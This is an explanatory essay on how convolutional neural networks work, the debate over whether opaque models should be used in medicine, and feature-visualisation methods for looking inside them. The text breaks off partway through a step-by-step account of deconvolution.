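# Convolutional neural networks: how far they can be explained, and whether unexplained models should be used

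## What a convolutional network computes and what its makers cannot explain

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to classify images. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over an image, layer after layer, and ends with a score for each possible label. A training procedure finds the filters, so engineers don't have to write them. Convolutional networks read handwritten digits, recognise faces and look for disease in medical scans, often very accurately. Their makers know all of the arithmetic but usually cannot say which features of an image produced an answer, which makes the networks opaque models. A feature is any property of the image that the network detects and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

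Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a convolutional network's makers cannot fully explain what it computes. Some would use a well-tested model without any explanation. Others inspect the network with pictures and heatmaps, or try to reconstruct its computation piece by piece. Still others would rather build networks whose reasons a person can read directly. The disagreement has practical consequences in medicine, where a prediction can be accurate and usable even though nobody knows what it is based on.

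### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its brightness in red, green and blue. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a typical network, which takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights. The program lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Take a grey image, so that each pixel has a single value, and a filter of three rows, each reading -1, 0, 1. Lay it over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with rows of 0, 0, 10. Each row contributes 10, and the total is 30. The same filter gives quite different totals elsewhere:

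| Patch (three identical rows) | Sum for one row | Total | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 (bright on the right) | 0 + 0 + 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 10, 10, 10 (uniform) | -10 + 0 + 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 0 (bright on the left) | -10 + 0 + 0 | -30 | 0 |

The last column shows the next step, rectification, which replaces every negative number with zero. After rectification, the filter responds only to the patch with a vertical edge that is bright on the right. Detecting the reversed edge takes another filter with the signs swapped.

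The filter and its rectification make up a unit, whose output, called its activation, is $\max(0,\ b + \sum_i w_i x_i)$, where $x_i$ are the pixel values, $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant also set by training. The program repeats this calculation with the same weights at positions across the image. The results form a new grid, the feature map, which records where the unit's pattern appears in the image and how strongly. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, and so produces 96 feature maps.

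Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so activations of 30, 0, 12 and 0 become a single 30. This discards the exact position of the edge, so the network's answer depends less on small shifts of the object. A filter in the next layer also covers more of the original picture, even if it is no bigger. In their review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) describe the usual expectation that early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts of objects and late layers detect whole objects.

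From the second layer on, each filter takes in all the feature maps of the layer below instead of pixels. A 3-by-3 filter over 96 maps combines 864 numbers, each of which is another unit's response to a patch of the image. A person can print a first-layer filter as a small picture and see that it detects edges. The weights of a second-layer filter don't form such a picture, and the inputs to a fifth-layer filter have already passed through four layers of filters.

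The example network feeds the remaining 9,216 numbers into its top layers, which are "fully connected", meaning that every unit receives every number from the layer before. The last layer gives one score per class. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

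### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are arbitrary starting values and the network's answers are useless. The training program runs the network on a labelled image and computes a penalty, called the loss, that is large when the network gave the right label a low probability. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 2.3 if the right label got 10% and about 0.1 if it got 90%.

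The program then works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of these numbers is a gradient. Several of the explanation methods also use a gradient, but they compute it for the pixels of one image, with the weights held fixed. The program then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the number for a weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.02. This is gradient descent, and the learning consists only of a very large number of such steps. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million images in batches of 128 and went through them all 70 times, updating every weight roughly 700,000 times. Training took 12 days on one graphics processor.

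Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whether or not the network ends up classifying images for sensible reasons. It might have memorised its examples, so developers keep back a set of labelled images that play no part in training and count the mistakes on those. This held-out test measures how often the network is right on new images of the same sort, but doesn't show what the network based its answers on.

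### The 2012 result, and the remark that followed it

Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but as Hadji and Wildes recount, for a long time most computer vision systems used hand-designed operations to turn an image into a useful description, and only the final classifier learned from data. A convolutional network learns the description as well.

In 2012 ImageNet, a project built around a huge collection of labelled photographs, held a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights. Its top-5 error was 16.4% using only the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra data. The best entry that was not a convolutional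 network, from a team at the University of Tokyo, combined several hand-designed descriptions of the image and had an error of 26.2%. In a later analysis, ImageNet found that the Toronto network did better than the Tokyo entry in nearly all the categories.

A year later Zeiler and Fergus, who had built a better version of the winning network, wrote that there was "no clear understanding of why they perform so well". They said that without one, improving the models came down to trial and error. To address this, they used a "deconvolutional network", which projects a unit's activation back onto the pixels that caused it. In 2018 Hadji and Wildes found that many researchers still used convolutional networks as "a black box that works". They said it was still unclear exactly what the filters have learned and why some designs do better than others.

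Many researchers have moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other from the start instead of working outwards from small patches. *ViT-5* (2026) reports, however, that plain transformers only match modern convolutional designs when both use a similar amount of computation. Convolution is still used in networks built for mobile devices and in medical imaging. *A survey of transformer-based architectures in medical image analysis*, which covers 128 studies from 2021 to 2026, found the most convincing gains in hybrids of the two designs and no unconditional advantage for transformers.

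### What people know about such a network and what they do not

The makers of a convolutional network know its arithmetic completely. They can list every weight and follow any image through every multiplication to the final score. Repeating the same calculation gives the same score. Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that one could in theory print the whole computation. However, nobody could understand the whole printout.

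Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot say, by inspecting it, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. Similarly, a doctor can defend a diagnosis by pointing to a feature of the case at hand ("This patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to past experience ("You have the same symptoms as earlier patients who had cancer"). Someone who asks why an image got a certain answer usually wants the first kind of explanation, and most of the dispute over convolutional networks is about inference-opacity.

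Søgaard argues that the two kinds of opacity also have different causes. He takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short chain of if-then questions), adds one property of neural networks and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Size makes it opaque, since a decision tree with a million nested questions is as hard to grasp as a network. Continuous numbers do not, and neither do bends in the function, like the one rectification introduces, since people can understand an income tax with a threshold, which has the same kind of bend. Training-opacity comes instead from learning in small steps whose result depends on the order of the examples. Even a network with only two weights would have it, because thousands of images would have nudged each weight in a sequence that developers seldom record.

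A possible objection is that a decision tree tests for things with names, such as colour or shape, whereas a unit inside a network stands for nothing in particular. Søgaard replies that scientists routinely combine quantities, and that mass is no harder to understand for being the product of volume and density. This is more persuasive for mass, which physicists had already named, than for a unit that combines 864 outputs of other nameless units, though Søgaard would count that difficulty as one of size too. He admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, but it seems hard to deny that it is one source. Removing 19 of every 20 weights from a network with a million still leaves 50,000, so an explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of the computation. The part it keeps may or may not be faithful to what the network actually computes.

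### A network that steered by the grass

Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, found in 1991 that inference-opacity can put a vehicle off the road. His driving network was tiny and was not convolutional. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network in which a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed five intermediate units, and these fed 30 outputs ranging from a sharp left turn to a sharp right. Training took about five minutes. A person drove while the program adjusted the weights until the network's steering matched the person's.

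One such network drove well on a highway for about four miles, then swerved when it reached a bridge. Pomerleau recalled having to grab the wheel when he was interviewed a quarter of a century later for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) explained the swerve by drawing the weights of each intermediate unit as a picture. The largest weights were in the upper corners of the image, away from the road. The two miles of highway used for training had grass along the entire left side. The further left the vehicle drifted, the bigger the patch of grass in the upper left corner, so the size of the patch was a good guide to how far to turn right, and the network learned to rely on it. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. In a test on recorded images, the steering error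 more than doubled on those that showed a guardrail.

Researchers now call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but not where the model will be used. Pomerleau doubted that more miles of training would have removed it. Grass is a good guide almost everywhere, so gradient descent would still produce a network that relied on it, with slightly smaller errors on most of the road and a large error at the occasional bridge. Adding random speckle to the training images, a standard remedy, made the steering worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. Pomerleau fixed the problem by adding false objects to the training images or recolouring existing ones, mostly near the upper corners, so that the corners were no longer a reliable guide. The retrained network crossed the same bridge and in its best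 run went 21.2 miles without help.

Scientific American presents the episode as an early example of the black-box problem, and says that Pomerleau found the cause only after extensive testing of the network's responses. The thesis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that neural networks "are not just black boxes". Both views are fair for a network of that size. It had fewer than 5,000 weights, and each intermediate unit connected directly to the pixels, so a person could view each unit's weights as a picture of the road. The network that won in 2012 had 60 million weights, and only its first layer connected directly to the image.

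## The case for relying on tested models without an explanation

Some researchers think it is usually unnecessary to look inside a network as Pomerleau did. They would judge a network by testing it on cases it has not seen. If it does well on enough of them, they would use it, even if no one can say what its answers are based on.

### Accuracy first, then understanding

The statistician Leo Breiman argued for this order eleven years before the 2012 ImageNet contest. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his profession into two cultures. Both start from the same picture, in which nature takes in some variables $x$, such as a patient's blood tests, and turns them into an outcome $y$, such as survival, by a process that nobody sees. "Data modellers" assume an equation for that process. A common choice is linear regression:

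$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Mx_M + \text{noise}$$

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. "Data modellers" assume a formula for the process that produces $y$, estimate the numbers $b$ in it from the data, and read each one as the effect of its variable. "Algorithmic modellers" treat the process as unknown and look for any function, however complicated, that predicts $y$ well on data not used in training. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, which he had joined during thirteen years as a consultant.

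Breiman's main complaint about data models was that the numbers $b$ describe the equation, and they describe nature only if the equation is about right. A model that anyone can read may therefore give a clear explanation that is wrong. One university statistician fitted a linear regression to the salaries of a faculty, using gender and 25 variables for academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear equation suited the data. The standard checks would not have helped much, because when Breiman simulated a problem with seven variables, they did not reject a linear equation until the true relationship was extremely curved.

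Often several readable models also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting models usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each gives a different account of which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film whose witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Neural networks have the same problem. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on the same data, with different starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

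Breiman then compared decision trees, which are easy to read, with "random forests", which grow 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and let them vote. These are some of the error rates on test data:

| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

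Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He knew why people liked trees. After he showed a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal cases, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet. Breiman still advised people to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

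Breiman did want explanations, provided that they came from an accurate model. In records of 155 hepatitis patients, predicting that everyone would survive gave an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the usual readable equation for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose. Two variables stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. The regression had identified two other variables as important, but using just those two gave an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone would survive. He concluded that the more accurate model was also the better source of information about the disease. The difference between 17.4% and 12.3% is only about eight patients, so the example illustrates his conclusion more than it proves it.

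Breiman also named the one assumption in the theory of algorithmic modelling, that all cases come independently from the same source. It held for his test sets, since most were random samples of the data he already had. It also held for Pomerleau's network on the highway, but no longer held at the bridge.

### People cannot explain themselves either

Several defenders of opaque networks compare them with people. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Scientific American in 2016 that people trust their brains all the time but have no idea how they work. In the same article, Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique in Paris, said that a doctor will give some reasons for a diagnosis if asked, but that doctors need about two decades to become good at their work, since they can't learn what they need from books alone.

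Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the 2012 contest, told Wired in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations. He said that people who have to explain a hiring decision make up a story, and that a neural network has a similar problem because its knowledge is spread over perhaps a billion numbers. He also argued that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, engineers would have solved the problem long ago. Hinton would regulate these systems by how they perform, using experiments to find out whether they are biased or, for self-driving cars, whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. His point about rules suggests that a short explanation would leave out part of what makes a network accurate.

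John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes Zerilli and colleagues' observation that people are often mistaken about their own motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. Some conclude that doctors should worry no more about an opaque network than about a colleague's recommendation or their own reasoning. This is a good argument against banning opaque models outright, but, as Hatherley and colleagues point out, it doesn't settle whether a readable model would be better.

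Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, took the same side in a 2017 debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability. The debate was held at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) recounts that LeCun said people always choose an opaque model that is 99% accurate over a perfectly interpretable one that is 90% accurate. Among 10,000 patients, the opaque model would make 100 mistakes instead of 1,000. He concluded that people don't care much about interpretability and mainly want reassurance that the model works.

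The choice is easy partly because LeCun made the gap in accuracy so large. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), denies that there has to be a gap. The source of the 99% also matters, because a good test score is reassuring only about the conditions of the test. Someone choosing between the two models needs to know whether the chosen model will be used under those conditions.

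LeCun still held this view in December 2023, when he discussed medical AI with the cardiologist Eric Topol at an event run by the medical AI company Nabla. In *AI in Healthcare*, Nabla's summary of the event, Cassan reports that LeCun called most human explanations rationalisations and said that passengers trust a cab driver's brain without an explanation of it. He put more weight on testing and clinical trials than on explainability. Topol agreed that accuracy and benefit to patients come first, but he deplored how little solid evidence supports many of the algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for anyone who relies on testing instead of explanation.

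### London's argument from medicine

Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, described to Scientific American how relying on accuracy alone might affect a patient. In his example, a network trained on old mammograms, labelled by which women later developed breast cancer, might pick up signs of cancer that no doctor knows about, in tissue that looks healthy. Even if the network's predictions were very accurate, a woman might have to decide whether to have a preventive mastectomy without knowing what her risk factor was.

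Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine can accept predictions of this kind. People expect experts to explain themselves, and a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand loads and materials well enough to work out the answer from theory. Doctors seldom have a theory that complete. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain how it works. Theories of disease are also poor guides to which treatments will work. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials before approval fail there.

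London next argues that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. A similar mistake led doctors to treat late-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In both cases the doctors could explain what they were doing, and the explanation made it harder to see that the treatment did not work as promised.

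London concluded that where people know little about causes, measured accuracy deserves more weight than explanation. A less accurate diagnostic model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for further tests. Without good evidence of an offsetting benefit, he wrote, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". He added that readable models also carry a risk, because people who see which variables a model uses may mistake them for causes and try to treat them.

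London did not think that a high score on a held-out test was enough. He set conditions for using an opaque model:

- Regulators should limit the model to specific tasks for which developers have shown that it is accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.
- Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of places and patients it will meet, and should look for the point at which its accuracy breaks down. This includes external validation, which means testing on data from places or times that supplied none of the training data.
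- Before doctors use it, a prospective trial, which follows new patients from the start, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.
- Once it is in use, someone should keep auditing it, because clinical conditions change.

The comparison with drugs is only partly convincing. A tablet of aspirin contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's input changes whenever a hospital buys a different scanner. Aspirin had also been used for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, while a new network has no such record. London's conditions partly answer both objections, but they make his position far more demanding than the claim that accuracy is enough. A network depends more on varied test data and continued auditing than a drug would.

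*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) grants that if doctors may prescribe drugs they cannot explain, they may also be justified in relying on a generally reliable AI system. But it objects that medicine is also a relationship between people. An opaque model's internal workings arguably cannot count as a reason, because nobody can follow or evaluate them. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient that it has helped many people with the same condition, and a doctor using a well-tested network could say something similar. In Søgaard's terms, this justification appeals to past cases, and the woman in Vedaldi's example would learn nothing from it about her own mammogram.

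### When reliability justifies belief

In 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma based this position on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if they know nothing about the retina. Durán and Jongsma apply "computational reliabilism" to medical algorithms. Evidence that an algorithm is reliable can come from checking the program, comparing its results with the world, testing its stability when conditions vary, reviewing its earlier successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge, without anyone reading the model's weights. They add that a doctor may be justified in believing a result and still need further reasons to act on it.

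Reliabilism faces a well-known difficulty, the generality problem. Any single result can be classed under many processes, and these may not be equally reliable. Suppose that a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. Fixed scanners took 900 of them, and the network gets 882 of those right (98%). Portable scanners took the other 100, and it gets 68 right. A doctor holding a portable scan should go by the 68%, not the overall 95%, but can do so only if the testers recorded which type of scanner took each image and compared the results. A person who knew which features the network used might suspect the problem without that comparison. Whether testing finds such faults in practice has to be judged from the trials of deployed systems.

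### Practice often comes before theory

Researchers also have practical reasons not to wait for explanations. Breiman's first lesson from consulting was that clients pay for a good solution. Academic research has similar incentives. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complained in 2018 that a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm beat a benchmark (a standard test for comparing programs) than if it helped explain how the software worked. Explanations also take time, and one is seldom enough. Hatherley and colleagues note that an explanation written for engineers is of little use to a doctor, and one simple enough for patients may not help the doctor either.

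Ali Rahimi of Google attacked these habits at the same 2017 conference. In his talk accepting a test-of-time award, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that researchers had methods that worked but did not understand why they worked.

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before theory explained them. The telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, partly because theorists aren't drawn to a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm. The field largely abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although they worked well in many situations, because their training wasn't guaranteed to succeed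 and other methods had better proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experienced researchers knew. He said he wasn't asking for more mathematics for its own sake. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Benjamin Recht called for controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, instead of "trying things until they work", and said they did not want to slow the pace of invention. They thought "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. To show why this mattered, they said that just changing the order in which a program adds up numbers could make gradient descent arrive at a dramatically different solution.

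The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests, since LeCun also wanted better theory and was organising a workshop on it. They were also arguing about why the training methods work in general, not why a network gave one patient a certain answer. LeCun's history shows that people can make good use of a technology before they understand it, but it offers little evidence of how often they came to harm in the meantime, which is what one would most want to know for medical use.

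### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research argued against LeCun in the 2017 debate. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes his best-known example, which dates from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

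The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent home some of the people who most needed care. The researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about.

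A held-out test would not have revealed this. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, and most of them had survived, so the network's prediction of low risk would have looked correct. External validation would not have revealed it either at any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. This case is more troubling for LeCun's position than an ordinary shortcut, which at least produces errors when someone tests the model in a new place.

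London replied that the model correctly estimated the risk of dying given the usual care, so it was not biased or mistaken. A hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than the usual care. It could not estimate the risk of dying without treatment, because the data lacked the necessary treatment details. With those details, London said, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He concluded that people should work out which decisions a data set can support and then test the model on exactly those decisions.

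The computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his work on cause and effect, had also worried about the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing what would change it. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he looked back on Breiman's two cultures and recalled being unhappy with the emphasis on prediction. Pearl wanted to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. A hospital would need the second kind to work out what would happen if it treated asthma patients differently.

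London is right about what the model predicted, but someone still has to notice the problem. The researchers noticed it, without putting patients at risk, because they could read a rule that looked absurd to anyone who knew medicine. A prospective trial would also have revealed it, but perhaps only after the hospital had sent asthma patients home and some of them had become much sicker.

London and Caruana also disagree about whether choosing a readable model means losing accuracy. London describes the transparent models that Caruana preferred as less accurate. By Caruana's account, the newer transparent model was as accurate as the best neural networks. If so, the hospital would have lost no accuracy by using it. This doesn't settle the question for convolutional networks, because pneumonia records have named entries, such as "asthma", which a doctor can recognise as odd, whereas an image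 is made of pixels. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana accepts that the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible, and concludes that this limits how accurate a model hospitals can safely use.

### Questioning a doctor and questioning a network

One reply to Baldi and Hinton is that you can question a person. Two radiologists who disagree about a scan can ask each other what they saw. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a "reconciliation problem" with AI systems, which is that clinicians cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with a system if they cannot understand how it reached its output.

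A network's accuracy alone gives a doctor some guidance on what to do when the two disagree. Suppose that each scan has a yes-or-no answer, that the doctor is right about 85% of scans and the network about 95%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 18.5% of scans: the network will be right on 14.25% and the doctor on 4.25%. A doctor who always accepts the network's answer will therefore be right in 77% of the disagreements. This policy is rational, and the doctor could follow it without any explanation of the network's answers. But the doctor's original answer was right in the other 23%, and the doctor cannot tell from the network's accuracy which cases those are. A reason that the doctor could check might help to identify them.

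The reasons people give for their judgements can be useful even if, as LeCun would say, they are mostly rationalisations. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone arrived at a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A radiologist who points to a pale patch on a scan may be wrong about what first made them suspicious, but a colleague can still look at the patch and decide whether it is a good reason to suspect a tumour.

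Developers can also test a network in a way they could not test a person. They can run it on thousands of altered copies of one scan and record every change in the score, and it will not get tired or remember its earlier answers. London considered it an advantage of computer models that people can measure and improve their reliability more easily than that of the "neural networks" in clinicians' heads. This answers the objection mainly for developers, who have time for such experiments, and does little for a doctor with a patient in the room.

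### What clinicians do with the answer

Hatherley and colleagues object instead that London's argument assumes a more accurate model leads to healthier patients. They say this doesn't follow, because a network's diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it sensibly. This objection would stand even if the network were as accurate as its makers believed.

They start with what clinicians want. In interviews with pathologists, Carrie Cai and colleagues found that some wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible. Others only wanted it to point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge for themselves, and one of these said that it didn't "have to be very accurate". This second group may care more about why the system marked a region than about its overall accuracy. If enough clinicians avoid opaque systems, patients don't benefit from those systems' accuracy, so designers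 have a reason to build interpretable ones even if the clinicians' preference is only a prejudice.

Hatherley and colleagues also think the preference may be justified because people respond to algorithms in peculiar ways. People with "algorithm aversion" keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and even though following it would give better results. Researchers have found this most often among experts in the relevant field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. A specialist using an opaque diagnostic network could easily belong to all three groups.

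This could mean that doctors do better with the less accurate of two models. Suppose that an opaque model is right 95% of the time, a readable model 90%, and doctors working alone 80%. If doctors follow the opaque model in half of all cases, chosen more or less at random, and use their own judgement in the rest, they will be right in 87.5% of cases. If they follow the readable model in nine cases out of ten, they will be right in 89%.

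These figures are invented, however. Hatherley and colleagues claim that a less accurate but readable model may lead to better health in some cases, but they don't report a trial in which one did. Not everyone shares the preference they describe, either. They mention a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public heard the arguments and then gave a view. The jurors were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other areas.

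Hatherley and colleagues also disagree with London less than it seems. They accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits and that the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them. London asks for trials that measure patient outcomes, which would reflect how doctors respond to the system as well as how often it is right. Deciding between the two positions would require giving an opaque model to one group of clinicians and a readable one to another, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

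## The case for looking inside: pictures of what a unit responds to

People who design networks have more reason to care what the units detect than a hospital that wants only accurate answers, because the alternative is trial and error, which is slow. Zeiler and Fergus needed 12 days to train one network, so trying ten designs one after another on their machine would have taken four months. They would then have known which design was best but not why, and would have had little idea what to try next.

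Scientists have a different complaint, that an answer alone does not give them knowledge. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, told Scientific American in 2016 that just distinguishing cats from dogs did not satisfy him, because a scientist wants to be able to say what the difference is. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist and programmer at Google, said in the same article that "the knowledge gets baked into the network, rather than into us". In Vedaldi's mammogram example, doctors could not study the unknown sign of cancer or look for its cause until someone worked out what it was.

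If looking inside a network helps designers, their networks should get better, which is fairly easy to check. Checking whether it produces knowledge is harder, because a picture of what a unit responds to can be clear and convincing without accurately showing what the network computes.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

To learn what brain cells respond to, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired strongly for edges at certain angles (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). A researcher can study a unit in a network the same way, by running thousands of photographs through the network and looking at the ones that activate the unit most. But if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether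 the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed making the image from scratch. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Their method, activation maximisation, holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the chosen unit's activation for the image $x$, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the size of the image, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The size has to stay at a fixed value $\rho$. Doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum in a first-layer unit, so the program could otherwise raise the activation for ever just by increasing the contrast. The program starts from random pixels and computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel. It moves every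 pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to size $\rho$, and repeats this until the activation stops rising.

For a first-layer unit, the result is the unit's filter, made stronger or weaker. Pomerleau got the same picture by drawing the weights of his driving network, but activation maximisation also works for deeper units, whose weights don't form a picture. Erhan and colleagues tried it on non-convolutional three-layer networks they had trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels square. They started from nine random images for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. With patches 20 pixels square, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they said that the method broke down. ImageNet networks take images with over 100 times as many pixels as those patches.

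Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network of that kind. They chose a class, such as "goose", and looked for an image $I$ with a high score $S_c(I)$ for it. Instead of fixing the size of the image, they subtracted a penalty for it:

$$\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Suppose that an image has only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, measured as differences from average brightness so that they can be negative. Let the class score be $3a - b$ and let $\lambda$ be 0.5. The program then maximises

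$$3a - b - 0.5(a^2 + b^2).$$

The slope is $3 - a$ for the first pixel and $-1 - b$ for the second. Both are zero at $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, so the best image is (3, -1), which is the filter itself. Its score is 10 and its penalty is 5, which leaves 5. Brightening the first pixel to 4 raises the score to 13 and the penalty to 8.5, which leaves 4.5. If $\lambda$ were 1, the best image would be (1.5, -0.5), the same pattern at half the contrast.

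In a real network, unlike in this fixed weighted sum, each pixel's effect on the score changes as the image changes, because rectification switches units on and off. The program therefore has to compute a new gradient at every step, and the peak where it stops may not be the highest.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability that softmax computes from it, because the program can raise a probability by lowering the other classes' scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 67%. If the other two scores fall to -1 and -2, its probability rises to 94%, although the image contains no more evidence for it. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear. Maximising the score produced pictures with recognisable parts of animals and objects, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, sometimes repeated all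 over the picture.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximisation needs a carefully chosen starting image and doesn't show how far a unit's preferred pattern can vary. Their deconvolutional network starts from real photographs instead. It learns nothing of its own, but runs the trained network's operations in reverse:

1. The program runs a photograph through the network. At each max-pooling step, it also records the position of the activation that it keeps. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches".
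2. In the layer of interest, it keeps one activation and sets all the others to zero.
3. It unpools. If pooling had reduced activations of 30, 0, 12 and 0 to a single 30, the program puts 30 back in the first position, as the switch directs, and zeros in the other three.
4. It rectifies the result.
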